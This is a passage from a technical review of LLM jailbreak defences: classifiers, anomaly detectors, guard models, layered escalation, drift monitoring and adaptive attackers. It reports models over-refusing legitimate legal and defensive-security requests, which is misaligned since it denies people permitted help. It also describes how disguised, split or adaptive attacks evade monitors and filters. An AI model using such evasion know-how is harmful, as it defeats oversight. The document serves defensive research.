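The closest evidence comes from Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They split the statements of fact from 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court criminal-law judgments into 1,652 paragraphs and asked four small open models to extract the key information in English, French and German. They then repeated the request, with the user first claiming to be legal counsel for a national supreme court.

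On the English text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of paragraphs without the claim and 69.0% with it. The refusal rate of Apertus, a Swiss model, rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused at most 0.5% of paragraphs in any language, with or without the claim. How often a lawyer's request is refused could therefore depend heavily on which model the firm has installed.

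In every model except Qwen 3, claiming a legal role also significantly raised refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For Gemma and Apertus, it caused more refusals than an explicit instruction to ignore restrictions. Kucherenko and colleagues don't establish why. The models may have learned to associate claims of authority with jailbreaks, in which case they are refusing honest lawyers because attackers use the same framing.

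*Defensive Refusal Bias* analysed 2,390 security requests from students defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% overall, ranging from zero for log analysis to 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for making systems harder to attack. When the researchers removed statements of authorisation from the requests that had included them, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This drop makes it less likely that the 21.8% rate was high only because defenders mentioned their authorisation when the task was sensitive.

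A separate filter can block more harmless requests than the model behind it refuses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on the hardest part of OR-Bench. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary traffic, but they show why an operator needs to count blocks and refusals separately.

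### What to do with a flagged prompt

How much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. The table compares four responses to the 42 attacks and 9,999 benign prompts flagged in the earlier example.

| Response | The 42 attacks | The 9,999 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Block | All stopped | All refused |
| Send to a stronger classifier | About 41 stopped | About 1,400 refused |
| Ask for context | Stopped if the attacker gives up or answers badly | Delayed, and refused if the answer isn't good enough |
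| Log for review | Reach the model, and reviewers may find them later | Answered as usual, but a reviewer may read them |

Blocking is simple and immediate, but a 1% false-alarm rate is 20 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's current system refuses. Blocking also lets attackers cause harm by setting off the detector on purpose. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*, from the security company ESET, describes malware containing text that makes an AI tool refuse to analyse it.

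The figures for the stronger classifier are based on OpenAI's o3, which flagged 97% of reframed attacks and 14% of benign prompts on sensitive topics in Xin and colleagues' tests. At about one US cent per exchange, checking the 10,041 flagged prompts would cost $100, compared with $10,000 for all one million. The estimate assumes that o3 would do equally well on prompts that had already passed one filter and that another detector had flagged as unusual, which is doubtful.

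Escalation also lets the operator use a lower threshold. At 5% false alarms, a detector as good as MTK on Llama-3 would send o3 about 74 attacks and 50,000 benign prompts. At the same rates, o3 would stop 72 of the attacks for about $500, but would also refuse about 7,000 benign prompts. The operator would have to decide whether stopping 31 more attacks is worth refusing 5,600 more benign prompts.

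A stronger classifier that reviews only flagged prompts can't add refusals, but it may not remove many. In tests reported in *CT0* (2026), a small classifier with a low threshold caught 95.5% of disguised harmful requests and flagged 34 of 210 harmless ones. Sending the prompts with middling scores to a larger model cleared only three of those 34, and detection fell to 94.4%. Raising the small classifier's threshold instead cut the false alarms to 14, but detection fell to 88.9%. Kramár and colleagues had more success sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave a lower weighted error than either a probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

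Asking for context seems well suited to legal framing, because a lawyer can usually explain what a document is for. But an attacker can invent an explanation, and the Swiss court results suggest that an honest explanation may make some models more likely to refuse. Whatever judges the reply must be able to use it, ideally by checking it against something the user can't easily make up.

Verification has its own drawbacks. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes how Claude's safeguards stopped them while they were fixing a security flaw in a product they controlled. Applying for an exemption meant supplying identity documents, waiting several business days and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. This is one angry account, but the retention condition would be a particular obstacle for lawyers. Kucherenko and colleagues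 point out that confidentiality is already pushing legal professionals toward small models that run on their own computers.

MTK's developers recommend human review instead of silent blocking, partly because they expect false alarms on harmless role play and sarcasm. Logging a flagged prompt and letting it through avoids interrupting honest users, but the model may answer an attack long before anyone reads the log. At two minutes each, reviewing 10,041 flagged prompts would take about 335 hours, or eight hours for each attack found. Reviewers could instead label a random sample, and the operator could use the false alarms they find to reset the threshold. They could also suspend accounts that repeatedly send attacks. But for a law firm, even a sample might include privileged documents that nobody outside the firm should read.

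## Combining layers and checking the answer

Sending flagged prompts to a stronger classifier already combines two layers. Combining layers helps less when they miss the same attacks, and the number of false alarms it adds depends on which layers can block a prompt.

### Shared misses

Suppose the first filter misses 20% of attacks and the second detector, tested alone, misses 40%. If their errors are independent, 8% of attacks get past both (20% × 40%). If the detector catches only a quarter of the attacks that the filter missed, 15% get past both (20% × 75%).

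The detector's stand-alone score is the same in both cases. Out of 1,000 attacks in the second case, the detector misses 150 of the 200 that got past the filter and 250 of the 800 that the filter caught, for a total of 400. The two stand-alone rates only narrow the share of attacks that get past both layers to between 0% and 20%.

The correlation between the layers' misses settles where in that range the answer lies:

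share past both = m₁m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. In the example the square root is about 0.196, so a correlation of 0.36 gives a joint miss rate of 15%. At a correlation of 0.61 the joint miss rate reaches 20% and the detector adds nothing. Even a fairly good detector can therefore be useless when the correlation is well below 1.

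Coherent legal framings could easily produce such a correlation, since they can get past both kinds of detector.

### Which layer can block

The table assumes that each layer wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts and that the layers' errors are independent. In the last row, a third check reviews every prompt that either layer flags, and refuses 95% of the attacks and 10% of the benign prompts among them.

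| Arrangement | Attacks that get through | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 20% | 1% |
| Either layer can block | 8% | 1.99% |
| Both layers must agree | 52% | 0.01% |
| Either layer can escalate to the third check | 12.6% | 0.2% |

If either layer can block a prompt on its own, false alarms nearly double, and ten such checks would together block 9.6% of benign prompts. If the layers flag the same odd documents, the total grows more slowly as layers are added, but the false alarms repeatedly affect the same people. Requiring both layers to agree before blocking almost eliminates false alarms but lets through more than half the attacks.

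Escalation avoids most of this trade-off because a flag from either layer only sends the input to a third check. About 2% of benign traffic reaches that check, so it can be slow and expensive. But it can't catch attacks that both layers miss. If 15% of attacks get past both layers instead of 8%, about 19% get through overall, which is barely better than the first filter alone.

### Adding anomaly detectors to a guard model

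*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly measuring what an anomaly detector adds. Its benchmark, MOOD, tests guard models, which are harm classifiers that read a whole conversation. Commercial guard models have trained on so many known attacks that it's hard to find anything new to test them on, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and deception about the use of software tools, and then tested the guards on those seven.

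They added two anomaly detectors. One measures a conversation's perplexity under a model trained on safe conversations. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations on a new conversation and its activations on safe ones. The combined monitor uses a single score:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score

Feng and colleagues set λ as high as they could without reducing detection of familiar kinds of harm. They then set one threshold on the combined score so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. At least on familiar traffic, that 1% included any false alarms the anomaly detectors added.

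The table shows the share of 583 jailbreaks that each monitor caught. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the net gain from both detectors as a share of the jailbreaks the guard had missed.

| Model | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors | Net share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.4% | 36.7% | 43.8% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 44% |
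| Gemma 2 27B | 49.5% | 62.4% | 51.6% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.4% | 26.9% | 35.9% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.5% | 44.5% | 43.6% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.0% | 54.2% | 58.0% | 38% |

The detectors helped on all six models. On three of them, they caught about a quarter of the misses, as in the less favourable example above. On Gemma 2 27B, both detectors together did much worse than Mahalanobis distance alone, so adding a weaker signal can make detection worse.

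More guards of the same kind helped far less. Feng and colleagues trained five guards on Gemma 2 9B and used the highest of their scores. Together, the guards caught 48.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 46.3% for one guard. But the average detection rate across eight test sets (the seven new kinds of failure and one set of familiar harms) fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. The five guards' scores were highly correlated, so they mostly missed the same conversations. Both anomaly detectors raised that average to 45.7%.

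These gains come from guards trained without any jailbreaks. A commercial guard is trained on many, so it probably leaves fewer easy ones for an anomaly detector to catch. Training the guard on the other six kinds of failure also raised jailbreak detection on Gemma 2 2B to 44.1%, about the same as adding both detectors. The detectors also help less at a stricter threshold. At 0.5% false alarms on Gemma 2 9B, they raised the average across the eight test sets by only one or two points.

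The 1% false-alarm rate also applies only to conversations like those in training. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili to test the monitors on harmless but unfamiliar text. The guard flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% when combined with perplexity, 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance, and 97.8% with both.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference set cut its figure from 98.4% to 7.6%, with no loss of average detection. None of the attacks in the test were in Swahili, so the result doesn't show whether the detector could still catch a Swahili jailbreak afterwards. An operator who added 20 leases would have the same doubt about jailbreaks written as leases, and the benchmark has no separate score for legal framing.

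### Why the answer gives more away

All the monitors in MOOD read the model's answer as well as the prompt, which may explain some of what they caught. An attacker can choose almost any framing for the request, but the answer helps the attacker only if it includes the forbidden content. In Xin and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 29% of reframed prompts and 57% of the answers to them.

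Attackers can try to disguise the answer as well, but the model then has to do two difficult things at once. Cunningham and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack that disguised the output and to 32.3% under another. The drop differed a lot between the two attacks, so a disguise that reduces accuracy less may exist.

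Checking the answer can't distinguish an honest lawyer from an impostor who sends the same prompt, because both get the same answer. The operator must also either hold the answer back until the check finishes, which delays it, or stop it partway through, when the user may already have read something harmful.

### The meaning of the response

Tint (2025), in *PROOD*, describes a detector that embeds the prompt and the answer and joins the two lists of numbers. For a label such as "harmful or illegal", a language model first writes 200 prompts that fit the label and 200 that don't, and the protected model answers them all. PROOD fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group and scores a new pair Z by comparing the two:

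score = log( p₊(Z) / p₋(Z) )

p₊ is the likelihood of the pair under the distribution for the label, and p₋ is its likelihood under the other distribution. The score is positive if the pair fits the label better. PROOD learns from both harmful and harmless examples, so it is a harm classifier in the sense used here, although it is described as an out-of-distribution detector.

PROOD updates the score after every token of the answer and stops checking as soon as the score is conclusive either way. If the score is still inconclusive after 20 tokens, PROOD lets the answer through. A harmless answer continues from the tokens already generated, so none are wasted. The main work comes earlier, in creating synthetic prompts and answers for each new label.

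On AdvBench, PROOD had an F1 of 0.934 and an AUROC of 0.979. COOD, a similar detector that Tint adapted to read only prompts, had an F1 of 0.871 and an AUROC of 0.821. When Tint replaced PROOD's distributions with COOD's scoring rule, F1 fell only to 0.922. If that version also read the answers, as the paper's notation implies, most of PROOD's improvement over COOD came from reading the answers rather than from its distributions.

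The comparison is flawed, however, because two of Tint's figures for COOD can't both be right. Tint lists an AUROC of 0.821, but it also lists a false-alarm rate of 7.8% at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.876.

OR-Bench is a fairer test because its harmless and harmful prompts come from the same source. On it, PROOD's F1 averaged 0.927 across ten categories, compared with 0.891 for COOD and 0.911 for GPT-4 used as the detector.

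Neither benchmark shows how well PROOD detects successful jailbreaks. PROOD's training answers came from Llama 3, which probably refused many of the harmful prompts, so PROOD may partly be detecting refusals. A successful jailbreak produces no refusal, and the opening of the answer might read like any other helpful answer, especially if the first 20 tokens are the heading and recitals of a contract.

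### The entropy of the output

SENTRY uses the model's uncertainty instead of the meaning of its answer. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, reason that a well-trained model is confident both when it answers a harmless question and when it refuses a harmful one. A jailbreak puts the model in a less familiar situation, so it should be less certain which words to choose.

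SENTRY scores the first ten tokens of the answer. It multiplies each token's loss by the token's importance, measured by how much the sentence's meaning changes without it, and adds up the results. The importance weights sum to 1. Suppose one uncertain token has a loss of 3 and the other nine have a loss of 0.1. If the uncertain token has 30% of the importance, the score is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.97. If it is a filler word with 2%, the score is about 0.16.

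On Llama 3 8B, typical scores were 0.15 for benign prompts, 0.12 for plain harmful ones and 0.44 for jailbreaks. SENTRY caught every successful attack, and 72% of its flags were correct. On Vicuna-13B, which has weaker safety training, it caught only 33% of successful attacks. Rubenbauer and colleagues expected this, since the method relies on the confidence that safety training produces.

SENTRY would raise too many false alarms to work as a blocker. Rubenbauer and colleagues set its threshold at the 75th percentile of benign scores, so it flags about a quarter of benign prompts, or roughly 250,000 in a million. Its precision looks respectable only because attacks made up a third of the 150 test prompts.

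The comparison with Llama Guard is also uneven, because Llama Guard received only ten tokens of each answer and normally classifies much longer text. SENTRY beat it on most models. On Llama 3 8B, Llama Guard still caught half of the attacks, with fewer false alarms than SENTRY.

A score based on ten tokens may reflect an answer's opening more than its content. On one DeepSeek model, at least the middle half of the jailbreak answers had the same score to two decimal places, so the model probably opened most of them with the same words. The attacks used conspicuous methods such as personas and inserted words. A model that accepts a legal framing might begin with standard drafting language, which is easy to predict, so the answer would score low.

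### Answers that don't look like refusals

*NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual reference set with about 50 typical refusals. Its detector flags an answer if it is an outlier among them.

The detector first extracts the sentence that sounds most like a refusal or an apology and trims it to 15–20 words. It compares this sentence with the reference refusals, using embeddings and a similarity score called NegBLEURT. NegBLEURT matters because "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" have similar embeddings but opposite meanings. The detector then uses an isolation forest, as MTK does, to check whether the sentence is an outlier.

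On 161 harmful prompts, NegBLEURT Forest's accuracy was 0.894 with Llama-2-7B and 0.901 with Gemma-2-9B. It caught every successful jailbreak on both models but, judging by the published rates, mistook about one refusal in five or six for a successful attack. On Gemma, an older method that repeatedly alters the prompt and compares the answers was more accurate, at 0.988. But it did worse than NegBLEURT Forest when the researchers had already scrambled a quarter of the prompt.

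Every prompt in the test was harmful, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is unknown. It would presumably be very high, because a good answer to an ordinary question, such as how to remove a carpet stain, is nothing like a refusal. NegBLEURT Forest can only work after something else has identified the request as harmful, but a second detector has to handle prompts that the first filter classified as harmless. NegBLEURT Forest is better suited to checking which attacks succeeded in a safety test. Sleem and colleagues acknowledge that it takes considerable time and processing power because it repeats the outlier analysis for every answer.

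### An answer judged with its prompt

Anthropic's production system combines several of these ideas, although none of its parts is an anomaly detector. An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers beat it by splitting or disguising harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes and can stop the answer at any point.

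The researchers tested each version by paying attackers to try to make it answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single method got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Compute, relative to the earlier version | Production traffic refused |
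|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Reading the prompt and answer together roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities but took 50% more compute. Staging the checks offset that increase. In the final version, an activation probe sends only about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, so the system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. It refuses slightly more traffic than the previous two versions, but far less than the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its first published system.

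Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The evidence that this version is safer than the staged version that preceded it is weak. At the staged version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between one and two vulnerabilities, so finding one would be unsurprising even if the final version were no safer. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the staged version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

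The probe and the larger classifier work well together because their errors differ. On recorded attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on similar data. A probe combined with one small classifier missed fewer attacks than two classifiers combined, and used less compute. Feng and colleagues' five similar guards show the opposite pattern. Adding a method that analyzes exchanges differently seems to help more than adding another similar one.

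When the larger classifier joins in, the system combines the scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An anomaly detector could serve as another trigger for the larger classifier. If it escalated an extra 1% of traffic, the classifier would read at most 6.5% of exchanges instead of 5.5%, and no one would be refused merely for writing oddly. But the probe would have scored the added attacks low. If the system refuses when the final score is above 0, and the probe scores a disguised request at −4, the classifier would have to score that request above 4.9 for the system to refuse it. An operator would probably have to change the scoring formula for prompts the detector escalates. Cunningham and colleagues did not test such a trigger.

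### What the laboratories disclose

Documents from the second half of 2026 describe similar layers on newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions with the earlier Fable 5 involved no fallback, meaning that the safeguards never stopped the model from responding itself. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes this figure and adds that the biology and cybersecurity filters appear quite sensitive and can frustrate users. Fewer than 5% of sessions therefore involved a fallback, while the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of traffic. These figures aren't directly comparable,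 because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable's safeguards cover more subjects.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, added protections against misuse, and uses monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. OpenAI's safety overview also reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request. Disguised requests are often dangerous in this way, so the model may now refuse some attacks that a second detector would previously have had to catch.

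These figures and claims describe whole systems or the models inside them. To decide whether to add an anomaly detector, an operator would need to know how many attacks reach each layer and how many the detector stops that no other layer would.

### Where the defences give way

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tried to locate the weak layers from outside. They divided defences into four checkpoints by whether a check applies to the prompt or the answer, and whether it responds to literal wording or intent. They then ran 3,312 single-message tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with attacks aimed at each checkpoint.

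Each answer received a score for how much harmful information it gave away: 0 for a full refusal, 1/3 for a partial leak, 2/3 for most of the information and 1 for a complete answer. The average score is the severity-weighted success rate.

| Target of the attack | Severity-weighted success |
|---|---|
| Literal wording of the prompt | 13%, averaged over the models |
| Intent behind the prompt | 45% to 72%, depending on the model |
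| Checks on the answer | 72% to 79%, averaged over the models |

Attacks on literal wording did little better than plain harmful requests, which scored between 7% and 21%. Disguises that altered individual characters did worse than plain requests on all three models, and the models sometimes pointed out the disguise in their replies. Anomaly detectors catch these conspicuous attacks most easily, and the models were already refusing most of them.

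Attacks on intent present a harmful request as having a legitimate purpose, so they are the closest category to legal framing. Most of their successes were partial. On Claude Sonnet 4, only 3% of these attacks got a complete answer, but the severity-weighted rate was 45%. On GPT-5, the figures were 7% and 62%. An output check that looks only for complete instructions could let many of these answers through, and a study that counts only full compliance would class them as safe. Across all the tests, 22.6% of attacks got a complete answer, and the severity-weighted rate was 52.7%.

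The attacks aimed at checks on the answer also disguised the request's intent. Because they combined two methods, their high success rates don't prove that these checks are weaker than checks on the prompt. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju could see only the final replies, so they inferred the checkpoints and couldn't observe which one failed or confirm that a separate output filter was running. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every answer, including its own, and agreed with a human reviewer on 91 of 100 sampled answers. That is enough agreement to trust the large gap between literal wording and intent, but not small differences between models.

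## How detectors and attackers adapt

In most of the tests described so far, the attack did not adapt to the detector. Outside a laboratory, an attacker whose prompt fails can change it and try again, and the defender can then change the detector.

Detectors and attackers tend to adapt in a cycle. A defender deploys a detector, which stops the attacks that look unusual. Attacks that score as ordinary get through, so attackers reuse and share them. Once the defender notices, they add examples to the reference set, retrain the classifier or move the threshold, and attackers look for attacks that the new version scores as ordinary. This has already happened once with perplexity filters. Attackers moved from garbled suffixes to fluent ones, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a change-point detector to catch the fluent ones.

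Adaptation by attackers is a particular problem for anomaly detectors because it makes attacks look more like benign prompts. This reduces the total variation distance between the two distributions, which lowers the best performance any detector could achieve from the prompt alone.

An attack can also evade a detector that it wasn't designed to evade. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on 850 harmful requests, with and without suffixes from a published attack. Nobody had optimised the suffixes to evade MTK, yet on Llama-3 it flagged only 0.7% of the requests with them, compared with 96.9% without them.

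### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

An attacker who copies published prompts is usually easier to stop than an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the detector. The table shows which kind of attacker the main results involved.

| Source | What it tested | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguly and colleagues | T3 | Published benchmarks |
| Farzam and colleagues | FrameShield | Prepared prompts |
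| Tehabsim and colleagues | MTK and four other detectors | Published prompts |
| *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* | MTK | Published prompts, and adaptive attacks that all failed |
| Zhang and colleagues | JBShield | Published prompts, and adaptive attacks that rarely succeeded |
| Derya and Sunar | JBShield | Stronger adaptive attacks, which it did not withstand |
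| Xin and colleagues | Six filters | Published attacks, one of which also used a filter's verdicts as feedback |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Anthropic's classifiers | Paid testers who could adapt |

The other detectors were tested on fixed collections of prompts or fixed templates. MTK's developers acknowledge that stronger attacks than the ones they tried might succeed, as happened with JBShield.

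In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Detection rates measured on published prompts are therefore probably higher than they would be against attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Attacks change over time even when nobody is targeting a particular detector. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this makes a detector out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a harm classifier, rather than an anomaly detector, on the first month. When they left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

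They then retrained it every week without new human labels. The current classifier labelled the week's prompts, and the researchers added those labels to the training data as if they were correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this raised detection over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same rate as when people labelled every prompt.

Self-training was much less effective when it started with one week of labelled data instead of a month. The table gives detection rates at a 0.3% false-alarm rate.

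| Retraining | With human labels | With the classifier's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, self-training from one week of data led to 97.5% detection, compared with 98.0% without retraining. When the researchers started with a month of data but, to save resources, retrained only on the half of the prompts the classifier was least sure about, detection was 97.8%, also slightly below the 98.0% without retraining.

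The best results depend on jailbreaks changing slowly, which they do partly because of how the researchers built the dataset. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are samples of 76 published ones, paired with different requests, so each published jailbreak appears about 40 times on average. Wording that a classifier learns one week will therefore often appear again the next. Piet and colleagues also left out jailbreaks written for a single request, and someone using a legal framing might well write it that way. The 0.1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it amounts to fewer than 20 benign prompts.

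The self-trained classifier did poorly when attacks changed suddenly. It caught only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods absent from the dataset. Piet and colleagues had a second method for such cases, called active monitoring. When an answer looks harmful, their software separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request and tests that part with ten other forbidden requests. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the software flags the prompt.

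Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the same successful attacks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate. It checks what a prompt does instead of how it looks, so a fluent disguise gives no protection. But it misses jailbreaks that work for only one request, which might include a lease clause written around one particular task.

### Watching for a change in traffic

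A defender who can't label new traffic can at least watch for signs that it has changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes a monitor that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones. It calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over s of | F_recent(s) − F_reference(s) |

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1, but 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.30. In one of Leong's tests the threshold was 0.292, so that difference would have raised an alarm. To set the threshold in the main experiment, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and used the 97th percentile of those values.

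The main experiment had 800 runs with four classifiers and five kinds of change. In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream that had no change. With a window of 100, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. But the changes were drastic, because every later prompt came from a different and mostly harmful collection.

In simulations with fewer attacks, the monitor didn't detect at least 80% of the changes until attacks made up 20% of traffic. A running-sum detector did so at 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Attacks made up 0.01% of the one million prompts in the earlier example, so a monitor of total traffic would be unlikely to detect them, though it might detect a concentrated campaign.

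The monitor also depends on attacks changing the classifier's scores. When Leong used attacks that a classifier had wrongly scored as safe, that classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 tests. Those attacks are the most likely to survive the cycle. Harmless variety can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed ordinary questions with code, creative writing and longer conversations, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating it on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

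### Moving the threshold after an alarm

Leong also tested a way to make the classifier more cautious after an alarm without new labels. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's scores into a set of plausible labels. The software starts with n stored prompts whose labels are known. For each one it calculates an error, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. It then sets a threshold:

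q = the ⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error

ε is the share of mistakes the operator will accept. With 300 stored prompts and ε = 0.1, q is the 271st smallest error. For a new prompt, the software keeps every label whose error would be at most q. If exactly one label remains, the software accepts it. Otherwise it abstains, so the operator can send the prompt for a closer check.

Suppose q is 0.4 and the classifier gives a prompt a 70% chance of being harmless. The error is 0.3 for "harmless" and 0.7 for "harmful", so only "harmless" remains.

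If stored and new prompts are exchangeable, meaning every order of arrival is equally likely, the labels the software keeps will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over all traffic, so if attacks made up 0.01% of prompts, the software could label every attack harmless and still meet it.

A change in traffic breaks exchangeability, so the software gives more weight to stored prompts that resemble the new ones. Suppose 280 of the 300 stored prompts have errors of 0.4 or less, and the other 20, all written like contracts, have errors of 0.8. If contracts become common, the software might give those 20 a weight of 5 each and the others a weight of 0.8 each. The 280 prompts then hold only about 69% of the total weight, so q has to rise to 0.8 to cover 90%. Both labels then remain for the prompt in the example, so the software abstains.

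This correction assumes that similar-looking prompts are as likely to be harmful as before. The assumption fails if attackers start writing requests as contracts, because a prompt that looks like a contract is then more likely to be harmful than when most contracts were honest. Leong's version also estimates the weights only roughly, so it has no formal guarantee.

Reweighting often failed in practice. On paraphrased harmful prompts, one classifier's set included the correct label for 39.5% of prompts, down from 91%, and reweighting raised this share to 78.5%. For the other three classifiers, reweighting added at most 1.5 percentage points. The software distinguished stored prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every stored prompt the same minimum weight. This left the threshold almost unchanged, and the software reported no error. On a collection of public jailbreaks, reducing the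 embeddings to 32 numbers raised Llama Guard's share from 55.5% to 88.5%.

Leong did not measure how often the software abstained, so some of these gains may come from sending many more prompts for review. The stored prompts were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so it's hard to know how well the method would work on mixed traffic.

### Recognising a new kind of attack

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, try to detect when attackers have moved to a method the defender hasn't seen. Their detector, Persist-3, compares the activations produced by each incoming attack with stored examples of every known method:

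p = (1 + number of stored examples at least as unusual as the new prompt) / (n + 1)

If 4 of a method's 99 stored examples are at least as unusual as the new prompt, p is 0.05. Persist-3 uses the negative logarithm of p, about 3.0, as evidence that the prompt did not come from that method. It averages this evidence over the last ten prompts for each known method and keeps the lowest average, because the prompts need to fit only one known method to be explained. If the lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, Persist-3 raises an alarm, and the system escalates every later prompt in the stream.

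Qian and colleagues left out each of eleven published attack methods in turn. Persist-3 detected the omitted method in 45.8% of streams, and SR-DKW, a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known method. The team also measured what each version would add to MTK and to Prompt Guard 2, a jailbreak classifier from Meta, on attacks against Llama-2.

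| System | Successful attacks blocked | Extra prompts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | 0% |
| MTK with Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% |
| MTK with SR-DKW | 49.7% | 10.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 with Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 with SR-DKW | 40.0% | 16.1% |

These gains assume that escalation always stops the attack, and the streams contain only attacks. Ordinary questions would also match none of the known methods, so Persist-3 could raise alarms constantly on normal traffic. An operator would first have to separate out likely attacks, which is hard when the attacks look like legal work.

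New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate correlated with the distance from the nearest known method at 0.98. An attacker who makes small changes to an existing method may therefore never trigger the anomaly detector, although a detector trained on the original might still catch the variant.

### What adapting costs

Trying to evade a detector has two drawbacks for attackers. Disguising an attack can weaken it, and Xin and colleagues found that some of the attacks that evaded filters also succeeded less often overall. Repeated attempts can also expose an account. A detector that catches 41.6% of attacks, the best internal result at 1% false alarms, would flag at least one of five independent attempts 93% of the time. An attacker who learns from each failure would be flagged less often, and one who has a copy of the detector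 can practise without sending the operator anything.

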